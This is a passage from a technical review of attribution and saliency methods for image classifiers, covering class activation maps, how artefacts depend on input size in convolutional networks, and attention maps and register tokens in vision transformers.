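The larger gains came from fusing two maps. The researchers compute a second map from an earlier layer with a finer grid, enlarge both maps to the size of the image and add them. They combine grids of 8 × 8 and 30 × 30 cells for the brain scans, and 7 × 7 and 28 × 28 for the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC. The table gives the Pointing Game results for each version. "Single weights" refers to SVD-Grad-CAM, an older method that also decomposes the derivatives but reduces them to one weight per feature map.

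| Method | Layers | Brain tumours | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | one | 25.4% | 91.4% |
| Single weights | one | 20.5% | 90.0% |
| Single weights | two | 18.7% | 90.5% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | one | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | two | 43.3% | 94.7% |

On the tumours, the full method beat HiResCAM by 71% in the Pointing Game and by 14.4% in lift. Nearly all of the Pointing Game gain came from the second layer, which HiResCAM did not have in this comparison. A second layer did not improve the tumour maps with single weights, so the finer grid seems to help only when the weights vary with position. HiResCAM's weights also vary with position, but it was not tested on the same two layers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires the SVD.

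Fusion should help most when the target covers few cells of the deepest layer, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues put the threshold at about four. They argue that bilinear enlargement always places the map's highest point at the centre of a cell, so no weighting can put the peak inside a small target that lies between centres. They therefore require the target to span two cells in each direction, or four in total. This is stricter than necessary for the peak alone, since a square target one cell wide contains a centre wherever it lies. But a target two cells wide also always contains at least one whole cell, which is a more useful guarantee. The 40-pixel target is 1.25 cells wide and contains a whole cell in only about one position in 16.

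With a stride of 32, a target 64 pixels square covers four cells. If the original photograph were enlarged or retaken at a larger size, the target would reach 64 pixels at an image width of about 360 pixels, not far above the standard size. That estimate is an extrapolation, because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues varied the target size and the layers used but kept the input size fixed for each collection.

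Their results support the general trend. On the photographs, adding the second layer raised the Pointing Game score by 21 percentage points for objects that filled less than 5% of the image and by 1 point for those that filled more than 35%. EPG and IoU improved with fusion for small objects and worsened when larger ones were included. The change came between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the predicted four. But the argument for four cells concerns the position of the peak, which the Pointing Game measures, and that score was higher with fusion at every size. The EPG and IoU results are therefore weaker support for the threshold than they first appear.

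Pituitary tumours raise a further doubt, because Grad-CAM misses them too often for chance misalignment with the grid to explain. They cover 0.90 cells of the 8 × 8 grid on average, and a compact target of that size in a random position contains a cell centre about nine times in ten. Yet Grad-CAM's highest point landed inside them in only 1.3% of the images, about as often as a random point would, since these tumours fill 1.4% of the image. With the finer layer, where a tumour covers 12.7 cells on average, SVD-Fusion CAM's Pointing Game score did rise from 7.3% to 27.7%.

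The tumours' position may contribute. The pituitary gland lies on the midline of the head, and in a grid with an even number of columns, the middle of the image falls between two columns of cells. A small central tumour could consistently miss the cell centres in scans viewed from the front or from above. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues do not test this. Covering more cells does not guarantee a good map either. Gliomas and meningiomas cover similar numbers of cells in the coarse grid (2.5 and 3.0), but the fused maps hit 23.6% of the gliomas and 75.1% of the meningiomas.

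### Earlier attempts at sharper maps

Researchers looked for detail in earlier layers long before SVD-Fusion CAM. But these layers respond to edges and textures that many categories share, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at telling categories apart when they moved it to shallower layers of a ResNet. Gradients also become noisy there, a problem known as shattered gradients. To avoid this, *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, 2021) replaced the gradients with weights from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

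*LayerCAM*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, uses a separate gradient for each cell, as HiResCAM does, but sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying them by the activations. It then combines maps from several layers, so that the deep layers supply the rough location and the shallow ones the detail. Jiang and colleagues report that these maps were more effective and reliable than those from existing methods in tests of object localisation and segmentation.

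Poly-CAM does without gradients. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, start with the coarse map of the last layer and refine it one layer at a time:

refined map = enlarged coarse map × locally normalised map of the earlier layer

The method normalises each value in the earlier layer by dividing it by the average of its surrounding block, then multiplies the result by the coarse map. This distributes the coarse map's score for each block according to the earlier layer's values, so the method cannot recover a target that the coarse map has scored as zero. To find the weight of each feature map, the method uses the map as a mask on the image and records how the output changes. This takes extra forward passes for every feature map, as in the older Score-CAM.

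Englebert and colleagues tested Poly-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and subtracted the Deletion score from the Insertion score, so a higher result is better. With VGG-16, the best version of Poly-CAM scored .46, compared with .44 for LayerCAM and .40 for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, the scores in the same order were .39, .35 and .35. Poly-CAM's maps look much sharper than you would expect from these modest differences. All the images were 224 pixels wide, so the test doesn't show how Poly-CAM performs on larger ones.

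Four other methods tried to get around the grid in different ways:

- Augmented Grad-CAM, from 2020, runs Grad-CAM on many shifted and rotated copies of an image. The grid falls on a different part of the object each time, and the method solves for one finer map that fits all the coarse ones.
- CAMERAS, from 2021, passes enlarged copies of the image through the network and merges the resulting feature maps and gradients. Of all these remedies, it comes closest to using a larger image.
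- F-CAM, from 2022, trains an additional network to draw a full-size map, using the coarse map as a rough guide to what is object and what is background.
- FeatUp, from 2024, learns finer feature maps that match the network's coarse ones when reduced again. To do so it compares many slightly altered copies of the image, and one version also uses the edges in the photograph as a guide.

The first two take additional measurements from the classifier itself. F-CAM and the edge-guided version of FeatUp can also draw detail from the picture or from newly trained weights, so a sharp outline in their maps may show where the object's edge is without showing that the classifier used it. Eshghi and colleagues warn that high-resolution methods can amplify noise when the map is not closely tied to the category.

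### Does the sharpness come from the model?

Weight randomisation is a partial test of whether a map explains the network's classification. Researchers replace the trained weights with random ones, starting with the final classification layer, and check whether the map changes. If the map stays the same when the network can no longer classify anything, it cannot be explaining the classification.

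Some sharp maps fail this test. Selvaraju and colleagues combined Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method, to show details such as a cat's stripes. In later tests that Draelos and Carin cite, plain Grad-CAM passed, but the combined maps still looked convincing after the model's weights were randomized.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues repeated the test on 60 brain scans with five random draws. They measured the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomising the final layer. A lower correlation means the map depends more on the trained weights.

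| Method | Correlation with original map |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | .265 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | .280 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | .307 |
| Grad-CAM | .330 |
| Grad-CAM++ | .683 |
| LayerCAM | .920 |

LayerCAM had the best Pointing Game score of the older methods on these scans, at 30.7%, yet its maps barely changed when the weights were randomised, probably because it discards negative derivatives. With random weights, about half of the feature maps still have positive derivatives, and summing that many gives roughly the total activation in each cell. The map then shows where the network responds strongly to anything, which in a brain scan may often be the tumour. The test applied LayerCAM only to the deepest layer, although its designers meant it to combine several.

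SVD-Fusion CAM passes at this stage with one or two layers. When the researchers also randomised deeper parts of the network, the results varied too much between random draws to show whether fusion made the maps less dependent on the model. Englebert and colleagues report that Poly-CAM also passes in a test with VGG-16.

But passing the randomisation test does not prove that the fine detail comes from the model. A correlation over the whole image mostly reflects which large areas are bright, so it can fall because those areas have moved, even if the edges inside them still follow the photograph. A stricter test would compare only the detail within each coarse cell, before and after randomisation.

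### When the input is too small

Small inputs cause the same problem as small targets. *Malaria I* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds blood cells in microscope photographs, cuts each one out, resizes the cutout to 64 × 64 pixels and classifies it with EfficientNet-B0. The classifier reached 98.4% accuracy on cutouts based on the annotated boxes. But at this input size, its last layer has a grid of only 2 × 2. Grad-CAM++ maps from that layer had an EPG of .8343 for the box around the blood cell, almost the same as the .8340 that a uniform map would have scored.

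This result is almost inevitable because the box is in the middle of the cutout and fills about 83% of it, and therefore about 83% of each quarter. Before interpolation, EPG is about .83 whatever the four values are, so it cannot show whether the classifier used the blood cell.

Apurba and colleagues then tried earlier layers of the same trained classifier. One with a 4 × 4 grid put 88.31% of the map's total inside the box, compared with 83.46% for a uniform map, and it beat chance for all four stages of the parasite. The layer block just before it also has a 4 × 4 grid but gave no real improvement, so a finer grid was not enough without sufficiently developed features. Because the box surrounds the whole blood cell, the better result shows that the map tends to be weaker at the margin of the cutout, but not that it marks the infection.

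The original photographs contained more detail than the classifier received. Infected blood cells in these photographs are typically about 130 pixels wide, so shrinking them to fit a 64-pixel cutout removes at least half of the pixels across each cell. Cutouts of 224 pixels would have given the last layer a 7 × 7 grid, but the classifier would probably have needed retraining at that size.

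## Which artefacts in convolutional networks depend on image size?

Gradient-based methods score every pixel, so they avoid the coarse grid that limits class activation maps, but their maps are often noisy, with sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels that correspond to nothing in the scene. The architecture of convolutional networks causes part of this noise, as well as certain bands and shifts in activation-based maps. Some of these artefacts matter less as the image grows, and some disappear when the image is made one pixel wider.

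### Pixel gradients before training

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how a network's gradients change with the number of input values, d. They were studying adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered imperceptibly to make a classifier fail. An attacker who may change every input value by up to ε does best to push each one in the direction given by its derivative. The output then changes by about

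ε · ‖∂f/∂x‖₁

where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The larger this norm, the easier the attack.

The simplest case is a single neuron connected to all d inputs, whose derivatives are its weights. Before training, software draws these weights at random with a variance of 1/d, which keeps the spread of the output about the same for any number of inputs. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, so

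‖∂f/∂x‖₁ ≈ d · (1/√d) = √d

The ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, stays at about 1.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that deep networks scale the same way before training. The derivative of the output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Standard initialisation gives the weights of a neuron with m inputs a variance of 2/m, and each ReLU step blocks the signal about half the time. The 2 and the ½ cancel, so a path adds on average the product of its 1/m factors to the squared derivative. (Products of two different paths average to zero.)

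The product of the 1/m factors along a path is also the probability that a random walk follows that path, if the walk starts at the output and, at each neuron, steps back to one of its m inputs with equal chance. Every walk ends at some input value, so the probabilities for all d input values add to 1. If all input values have the same pattern of connections, each has a probability of 1/d. The typical derivative therefore has size 1/√d, regardless of the number and arrangement of the layers.

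When an image grows from 224 to 896 pixels a side, the input dimension d increases by a factor of 16. The gradient at a typical pixel shrinks by a factor of 4, and the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows by a factor of 4.

Average pooling changes this result. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over 49 cells at 224 pixels and over 784 cells at 896. Each cell's weight in the average therefore falls by a factor of 16, and so does the gradient of a typical pixel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove a general version for untrained networks, where averaging over n values divides the gradients by a further √n. Their theorems don't cover ResNet's shortcut connections, but the effect of the final average doesn't depend on those.

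| Change from 224 to 896 px, before training | No average pooling | Final average over all cells |
|---|---|---|
| Number of input values | 16 times larger | 16 times larger |
| Typical pixel gradient | 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller |
| ℓ1 norm | 4 times larger | no change |
| ℓ2 norm | no change | 4 times smaller |

### Gradients and attacks after training

To test whether training removes the effect, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. The networks used max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. On test images, the gradient's ℓ1 norm still grew in proportion to √d, although accuracy was the same at every size. On training images, the norm shrank during training and stopped depending on size. The researchers suggest that networks tend to return to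 their initial gradient properties on images outside the training set. Training on adversarial examples weakened the growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about that point.

Natural photographs 256 pixels wide and smaller versions of them gave essentially the same result, so the growth did not depend on the copied pixels. But because each image size had its own networks, these experiments don't show what happens when one trained network receives larger images.

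Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, directly measured how vulnerable networks are to attack at different image sizes. They shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, each at one of these sizes and some with defences against attack. They then searched for the smallest change that fooled each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the size of this change as a mean squared error, in millionths, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

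| Task | Network | 64 px | 400 px | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of food | ResNet-50, no defence | 13.5 | 1.72 | 8 times |
| Type of food | Most robust network | 316 | 56.8 | 6 times |
| Which AI generator made the image | ResNet-50, no defence | 6.93 | 0.053 | 132 times |
| Which AI generator made the image | Most robust network at each size | 71.1 | 3.08 | 23 times |

For the undefended food classifier, the typical change per value fell from 0.37% of the brightness range to 0.13%. Both are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, which is 0.39%.

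The theory predicts that the error needed to fool a network falls as images grow, but it doesn't predict by how much. If the ℓ2 norm and the classifier's margin of safety stayed the same, the error would fall by the same factor as the number of pixels rose, which is 39 between 64 and 400 pixels per side. The actual falls range from well below to well above that. One of the four architectures also resizes every image to 224 pixels per side first, yet the error needed to fool its undefended version on food images still fell by a factor of more than 6. The number of pixels that reach the network therefore can't be the whole explanation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of high-dimensional data or in the architecture of the networks.

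Both studies measure sensitivity to attack, not the quality of attribution maps. Their results don't necessarily apply to maps, because a map depends only on the relative sizes of the gradients. In the earlier formula for EPG, s / (s + b(1 − s)), b is now the average size of the background gradients divided by that of the target gradients. Multiplying all the gradients by 4 or dividing them by 16 changes neither b nor EPG. To conclude that maps of the same scene get worse, one must also assume that b rises as the image grows. This could happen if training shapes the gradients on the target while those in the background stay random. The ℓ1 norm can't show whether b rises, because it sums gradient sizes over the whole image without regard to position. If the larger image shows a wider view, EPG falls even when b stays the same, because s is smaller.

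### Checkerboards from pooling and stride

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) used a Fourier transform to analyse the noise in saliency maps by spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe broad regions, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Averaged over 1,000 images, gradient-based maps had more high-frequency power than perturbation-based maps, with Grad-CAM in between.

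Max-pooling is a main source of these fine patterns. Because only the largest value in each block affects the output, the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that position and zero to the others. Average pooling divides the gradient evenly across the block. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average pooling in ResNet-50, the high-frequency power dropped. An untrained ResNet-50 with max-pooling showed much the same pattern as a trained one, so the architecture alone can produce it.

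Stride also creates a pattern when the window is wider than the stride. The table shows how many windows cover each position in a short row of pixels, for windows 3 pixels wide with a stride of 2 and one zero added at each end of the row.

| Position | Left zero | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Right zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of 8 pixels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
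| Row of 9 pixels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When windows 3 pixels wide move 2 pixels at a time along a row, the number of windows containing each pixel alternates between 1 and 2, except near the ends. In two dimensions, a pixel belongs to 1, 2 or 4 windows, which makes a checkerboard. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern by counting the paths from each input pixel to the output. ResNet-50 has the checkerboard. VGG-19 normally doesn't, because its pooling windows are 2 pixels wide with a stride of 2, but the pattern appeared when the researchers widened those windows to 3 pixels.

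Checkerboard artefacts have a fixed spacing in pixels. A layer that halves the image produces a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels, and the next four such layers add patterns that repeat every 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. A larger image contains more repeats, and each covers a smaller share of the picture. The pattern may be less visible when a large map is shrunk to fit the screen, but it still affects any measure that ranks individual pixels.

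### Filtering the gradients

FORGrad, the repair that Muzellec and colleagues propose, removes the high frequencies from the gradient before the attribution method uses it. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, sets everything above a cut-off frequency to zero and transforms the result back. For each combination of network and method, the researchers tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the best Insertion score minus Deletion score. They then tested it on 1,280 other photographs. These are the results for ResNet-50, with higher scores being better:

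| Method | Insertion − Deletion, original | Filtered | μFidelity, original | Filtered | Seconds per 100 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | .18 | .28 | .40 | .39 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | .24 | .31 | .39 | .38 | 41 |
| SmoothGrad | .23 | .37 | .45 | .44 | 48 |
| Grad-CAM | .31 | – | .40 | – | 5 |
| RISE | .41 | – | .34 | – | 626 |

Filtered SmoothGrad comes close to RISE in less than a tenth of the time. VarGrad and SquareGrad, two newer gradient methods that already scored .36, did not improve with filtering.

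The gain may partly reflect a bias towards smooth maps in the measure, which was also used to choose the cut-off. The central spot that Danese and colleagues used as a control scored .38 on Insertion minus Deletion, against .20 for a random map. μFidelity, which was not used for tuning, barely changed. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to an opposite bias in μFidelity, since random maps with finer patterns score higher on it.

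Smoothness probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, because filtering the finished maps helped less than filtering the gradients. The filtered gradient also predicted the network's response to small image changes almost as well as the full gradient did, and better than shuffled or random gradients. The discarded frequencies therefore held little information about the network's behaviour.

Muzellec and colleagues tuned the cut-off only at 224 pixels and expressed it in cycles per image. In one of their examples, the best cut-off is 10 cycles, or waves about 22 pixels long. In an 896-pixel image, 10 cycles would mean waves 90 pixels long, and keeping the 22-pixel waves would require a cut-off of 40 cycles.

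The better choice depends on how the image grew. If it shows the same scene at higher resolution, a target that was 40 pixels wide is now 160 pixels wide, and 90-pixel waves can outline it as well as before. If it shows a wider view at the same scale, the target is still 40 pixels wide, and a filter that removes everything finer than 90 pixels would blur it into its surroundings. The cut-off should therefore follow the target's width in pixels, while still removing the worst of the checkerboards. This rule needs testing, because the best cut-off already differs between ResNets of different depths at a single image size. FORGrad also has less effect on vision transformers, which have their own artefacts (see the next section).

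### Uneven padding

A window centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the image. Most convolutional networks fill the gap with zeros, which is called zero padding. In the 8-pixel row above, the windows cover the zero on the left but not the one on the right, while in the 9-pixel row they cover both.

ResNet-50 halves the width of its input five times, and each halving treats both sides equally only if the incoming width is odd. A standard image enters these layers with widths of 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14, so the padding is uneven every time. An image one pixel wider gives 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15, and the padding is even throughout. *Mind the Pad* derives the general rule for ResNet and MobileNet networks:

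width = 32a + 1, for a whole number a

Making an image larger doesn't solve the problem by itself. Widths of 448, 896 and 1,024 break the rule at all five layers, while 1,025 satisfies it. VGG networks need multiples of 32 instead, because they don't pad when they shrink their feature maps. At 127 pixels, VGG-19 drops a row and a column at each of its five pooling steps. Its final feature map has three cells in each direction, which stand for blocks covering only 96 of the 127 pixels, and the pixels at the right and bottom have less influence on the output.

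Uneven padding can shift a Grad-CAM map. At 224 pixels, ResNet-50 has seven cells across the image, with the first centred on pixel 1, the second on pixel 33 and the last on pixel 193. The usual enlargement draws them as equal blocks centred near pixels 16, 48 and so on up to 208. Every cell lands about 16 pixels too far to the right and 16 pixels too low, which is a large error for a target 40 pixels wide. At 225 pixels there are eight cells and the errors are symmetric. Cells at the edges are drawn up to 14 pixels too close to the centre, and the error falls to zero in the middle. At 1,024 pixels the shift is still 16 pixels, but that is 1.6% of the width, compared with 7% at 224. These figures are calculated from the positions of the windows, and the trained weights could offset part of the shift.

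The weights adapt to uneven padding. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the 3 × 3 windows in each layer of several ResNets trained at 224 pixels. Most averages were nearly symmetric, but some next to the halving layers were clearly lopsided. Retraining at 225 pixels, with a constant row and column added to each image, removed most of the asymmetry. It also raised the accuracy of all five networks tested by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, although the extra pixels contained no information.

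Uneven padding can also affect what a network detects. Alsallakh and colleagues examined a traffic-light detector that found a light in one video frame and missed it in the next. When they gave the detector an all-zero image, its feature maps showed lines parallel to the borders, which thickened and moved inwards from layer to layer. A clearly visible traffic light inside one of these lines scored only 7%, but it scored highly again when the picture was moved up or down. Class activation maps can contain the same lines, even though nothing in the scene explains them.

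A band of this kind could be a faithful part of the map, since the padding does influence the model's output. Filtering it out would then hide a fault in the model, so it is better to change the network. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained the detector with mirrored values instead of zeros at the borders. Its average precision, a standard detection score, rose from 49.6% to 57% when they required a 50% overlap with the annotated box.

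*Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, by Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues, shows that central pixels have more paths to the output than pixels near the edge, and that zero padding reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it. The width of the affected border depends on the network's layers, so it covers a smaller share of a larger image. A 50-pixel border, for example, would take up 69% of a 224×224 image but only 19% of a 1,024×1,024 one. Larger images are therefore less affected by this artefact, unless software cuts them into small tiles and pads each one separately.

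### Networks that fit one input size

A network can become tuned to the exact dimensions of its training images. Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues show in *Mind the Pool* (2023) that accuracy drops significantly at some input sizes compared with others. They trace the problem to the arithmetic of pooling and other downsampling layers, which skews the weights to suit certain sizes. Their spatially balanced pooling removes the cues that let a network adapt to one size. Networks trained with it work better at arbitrary sizes and when the image shifts.

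*On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues, 2025) compared this solution with three others for ResNet-50: training at 225 pixels, a padding method that treats pixels outside the image as missing, and a blur before each reduction in size. All four made the weights more symmetric. The paper also tested the missing-pixel method on a network that labels every pixel of an image. If the network treats left and right alike, flipping the image should flip the labels. With the method, the share of pixels that passed this test rose from 91.4% to 93.6%, and agreement after a shift rose from 95.4% to 98.1%. The same test would work for attribution maps, and it needs no annotated targets.

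These findings, like the accuracy results of Touvron and colleagues and of Richter and colleagues, complicate any comparison of maps at two sizes. A fair comparison has to separate the effect of the input's size from the effect of the detail it contains.

### Separating input size from image detail

*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) provides a control for this purpose. Using brain scans rather than attribution maps, the study measures whether pairs of photographs that produce similar responses in a neural network also do so in a region of the human brain. The networks were trained on 32-pixel images, and it was unclear why the results changed when they received the 720 test photographs at sizes of up to 224 pixels.

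Leutenegger resized one copy of each photograph directly to the chosen size, and reduced another to 32 pixels before enlarging it to the same size. The second copy therefore had as many pixels as the first but no more detail than a 32-pixel picture. The same network processed both.

| Similarity to primary visual cortex | 32 px | 224 px, full detail | 224 px, 32-px detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | .046 | .023 | about .015 |
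| Untrained minus trained | −.001 | +.030 | +.035 |

The first two columns show that the trained network lost half its similarity to the brain, and the third separates the effect of input size from that of detail. Increasing the input size lowered the score by about .03, and the added detail restored about .01. With limited detail, most of the drop had already occurred at 64 pixels. In a higher visual area, the trained network's advantage over the untrained one was +.011 with full detail and +.003 without it, so that result did depend on detail.

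The brain finding has not held up well. When Leutenegger standardised the responses of the network's units, the gap between the untrained and trained networks grew by only .002 from 32 to 224 pixels, instead of .031, and the trained network was ahead at 224. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, then traced the untrained network's advantage to how the analysis normalised the brain responses. When a fitted model replaced the pairwise comparison, the trained network was ahead in two separate datasets. These corrections concern the similarity measure, which the control doesn't depend on.

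A saliency study could use the same design with three versions of each photograph:

| Version | Size given to the network | Detail | Target width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 224 px | 224 px | 40 px |
| Reduced, then enlarged | 1,024 px | 224 px | 183 px |
| Original | 1,024 px | 1,024 px | 183 px |

Comparing the first two maps would show the effect of input size, including the finer grid and any mismatch with the training size, and comparing the last two would show the effect of detail. The target fills the same share of the image in all three, so the chance level of EPG stays constant. Both widths are multiples of 32, so the padding in a ResNet is uneven in the same way each time. Researchers should also record the classifier's accuracy on each version, to tell a poor map from a poor prediction.

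The design works only for images that show the same scene, because in a wider view the target's share of the image changes along with the input size. Leutenegger also cautions that enlarged pictures are smoother than natural photographs of the same size, so a difference between the last two versions could come from the network's response to blur as well as from the missing detail.

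## What changes in vision transformers and vision-language models?

A plain vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and lets every square exchange information with every other. It has no pooling windows or zero padding, so it avoids the main causes of checkerboards and lopsided borders in convolutional networks. Its maps have other faults, and some appear even at 224 pixels, before the image is enlarged.

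### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image of side L into non-overlapping patches P pixels wide, which gives (L/P)² patches. It converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds a position embedding, a second list of numbers that encodes where the patch lies. Most ViTs also have a CLS token, which belongs to no patch. The classifier computes its scores from the CLS token after the last layer.

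Tokens exchange information through self-attention. Each layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v from every token. The weight that token i gives to token j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the queries. Token i then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different queries, keys and values. With 16-pixel patches, and leaving out the CLS token, the numbers grow as follows:

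| Image side | Tokens | Entries in one attention matrix | Cells in ResNet-50's last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 px | 196 | 38,416 | 49 |
| 448 px | 784 | 614,656 | 196 |
| 1,024 px | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 1,024 |

Doubling an image's side length multiplies the number of tokens by 4 and the number of attention entries by 16. At every image size, the ViT has four times as many positions as ResNet-50, so a target 40 pixels on each side covers about six ViT tokens, compared with 1.6 ResNet-50 cells. Each token can also use information from the whole image, so even a large object fits within its receptive field.

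A wider view can still dilute a small target, because a token's attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose the CLS token's weight on each target token is 100 times its weight on each background token. In the 224-pixel photograph, a 40-pixel target then receives 77% of the attention. In a wider view 1,024 pixels across, the same target receives 13%. If a better camera recaptures the original scene at 1,024 pixels, the target still receives 77%, because the numbers of target and background tokens grow by the same factor. Average pooling has a similar effect in convolutional networks, and in both cases the classifier's score changes along with the map.

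### From attention to an attribution map

The simplest map takes the CLS token's attention weights for the patches in the last layer, averages them over the heads and arranges them in a grid. It needs no gradients, but it is the same for every category. By the last layer, each token has collected information from all over the image, so a high weight on a token doesn't prove that the pixels in its patch mattered.

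Attention rollout tries to trace the information back to the input. Each layer adds the result of attention to the token's previous content, so rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity matrix I and multiplies the results across all n layers:

R = ½(Aₙ + I) · … · ½(A₂ + I) · ½(A₁ + I)

The map is the CLS token's row of R. Rollout ignores the values and the processing between attention steps, and it can't separate evidence for a category from evidence against it.

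Gradient-weighted attention makes the map specific to one output. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the output's log probability v with respect to that weight:

Ã = A · max(0, ∂v/∂A)

They set negative derivatives to zero because attention to those places would make the model less certain of its answer. Researchers have also adapted relevance propagation to transformers. Eshghi and colleagues warn that attention alone is not an explanation, partly because information also flows through the shortcut connections around each attention step. Grad-CAM can also work on a transformer if the tokens of a late layer are arranged in a grid and treated as feature maps.

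### Failures at the standard size

Grad-CAM++ performs badly on transformers even at 224 pixels. Danese and colleagues tested it on 247 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, using two convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16. The table of Pointing Game scores also includes WaFR and the central-spot control.

| Map | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
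| Grad-CAM++ | .806 | .834 | .377 | .443 |
| WaFR | .846 | .850 | .822 | .781 |
| Central spot | .692 | .692 | .692 | .692 |

On both transformers, Grad-CAM++ pointed at the object much less often than the central spot did. The transformers' 14 × 14 token grid is finer than ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid, so coarseness does not explain the result. WaFR, which uses only the model's outputs, found the objects about as often with the transformers as with the convolutional networks, so the transformers' outputs did depend on the objects. The Grad-CAM++ maps also barely predicted how the transformers responded when patches were hidden. Their μFidelity was −.011 with ViT-B/16 and .029 with DeiT-B/16, compared with .360 with ResNet-50.

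One likely reason is that Grad-CAM++ uses the transformer's last block, where the patch tokens can affect the score only through the one remaining attention step before the classifier uses the CLS token. Danese and colleagues don't test this explanation, and they tested the transformers only at 224 pixels. But their results show that a poor Grad-CAM++ map from a transformer at 1,024 pixels would be weak evidence that image size matters, unless the same model produced good maps at 224.

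### High-norm tokens in the background

Some background tokens attract attention that has little to do with their pixels. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found them in DINOv2, a family of ViTs trained on images without labels. In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had an ℓ2 norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm tokens mostly came from patches that looked much like their neighbours. They formed around layer 15 of 40 and only after the first third of training.

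Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to test what a single token contains. The models predicted a token's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing their own patch's pixels. But a classifier identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time from one high-norm token, and only 17.1% of the time from one ordinary token. The researchers conclude that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

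These tokens distort attention maps because the CLS token attends to them strongly, as *Beyond Semantics* (2026) describes. The map then has bright dots on a patch of sky or wall. The network uses the information stored there, but most of it came from elsewhere in the picture. One dot is enough to make the map fail the Pointing Game, and the dots can also make the rest of the map too faint to read.

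Registers are extra tokens that give the network somewhere else to store this information. They start from learned values that don't depend on the image, take part in attention in every layer, and are dropped at the output. Darcet and colleagues retrained three kinds of ViT with registers, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all of them. One register removed the visible artefacts, but they used four in most experiments, which added less than 2% to the computation.

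To test whether the cleaner features were more useful, they ran LOST, a method that finds objects without labels. The table shows how often LOST correctly located an object in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs.

| Model | Training | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images only | 35.3% | 55.4% |
| DeiT-III | category labels | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | images with captions | 38.8% | 37.1% |

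OpenCLIP didn't benefit, probably because LOST used its attention values, which already showed no artefacts. The original DINO, which doesn't have high-norm tokens, still did better than any of these models, at 61.9%.

### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

High-norm tokens reappeared in larger models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports them in a 7-billion-parameter model, in the background of images. Registers eliminated them. Another remedy, value gating, removed the clear outliers but raised the norms overall, and a change to the attention mechanism left some high-norm patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to remove high-norm tokens from existing models without retraining, by editing the activity of the neurons that create them.

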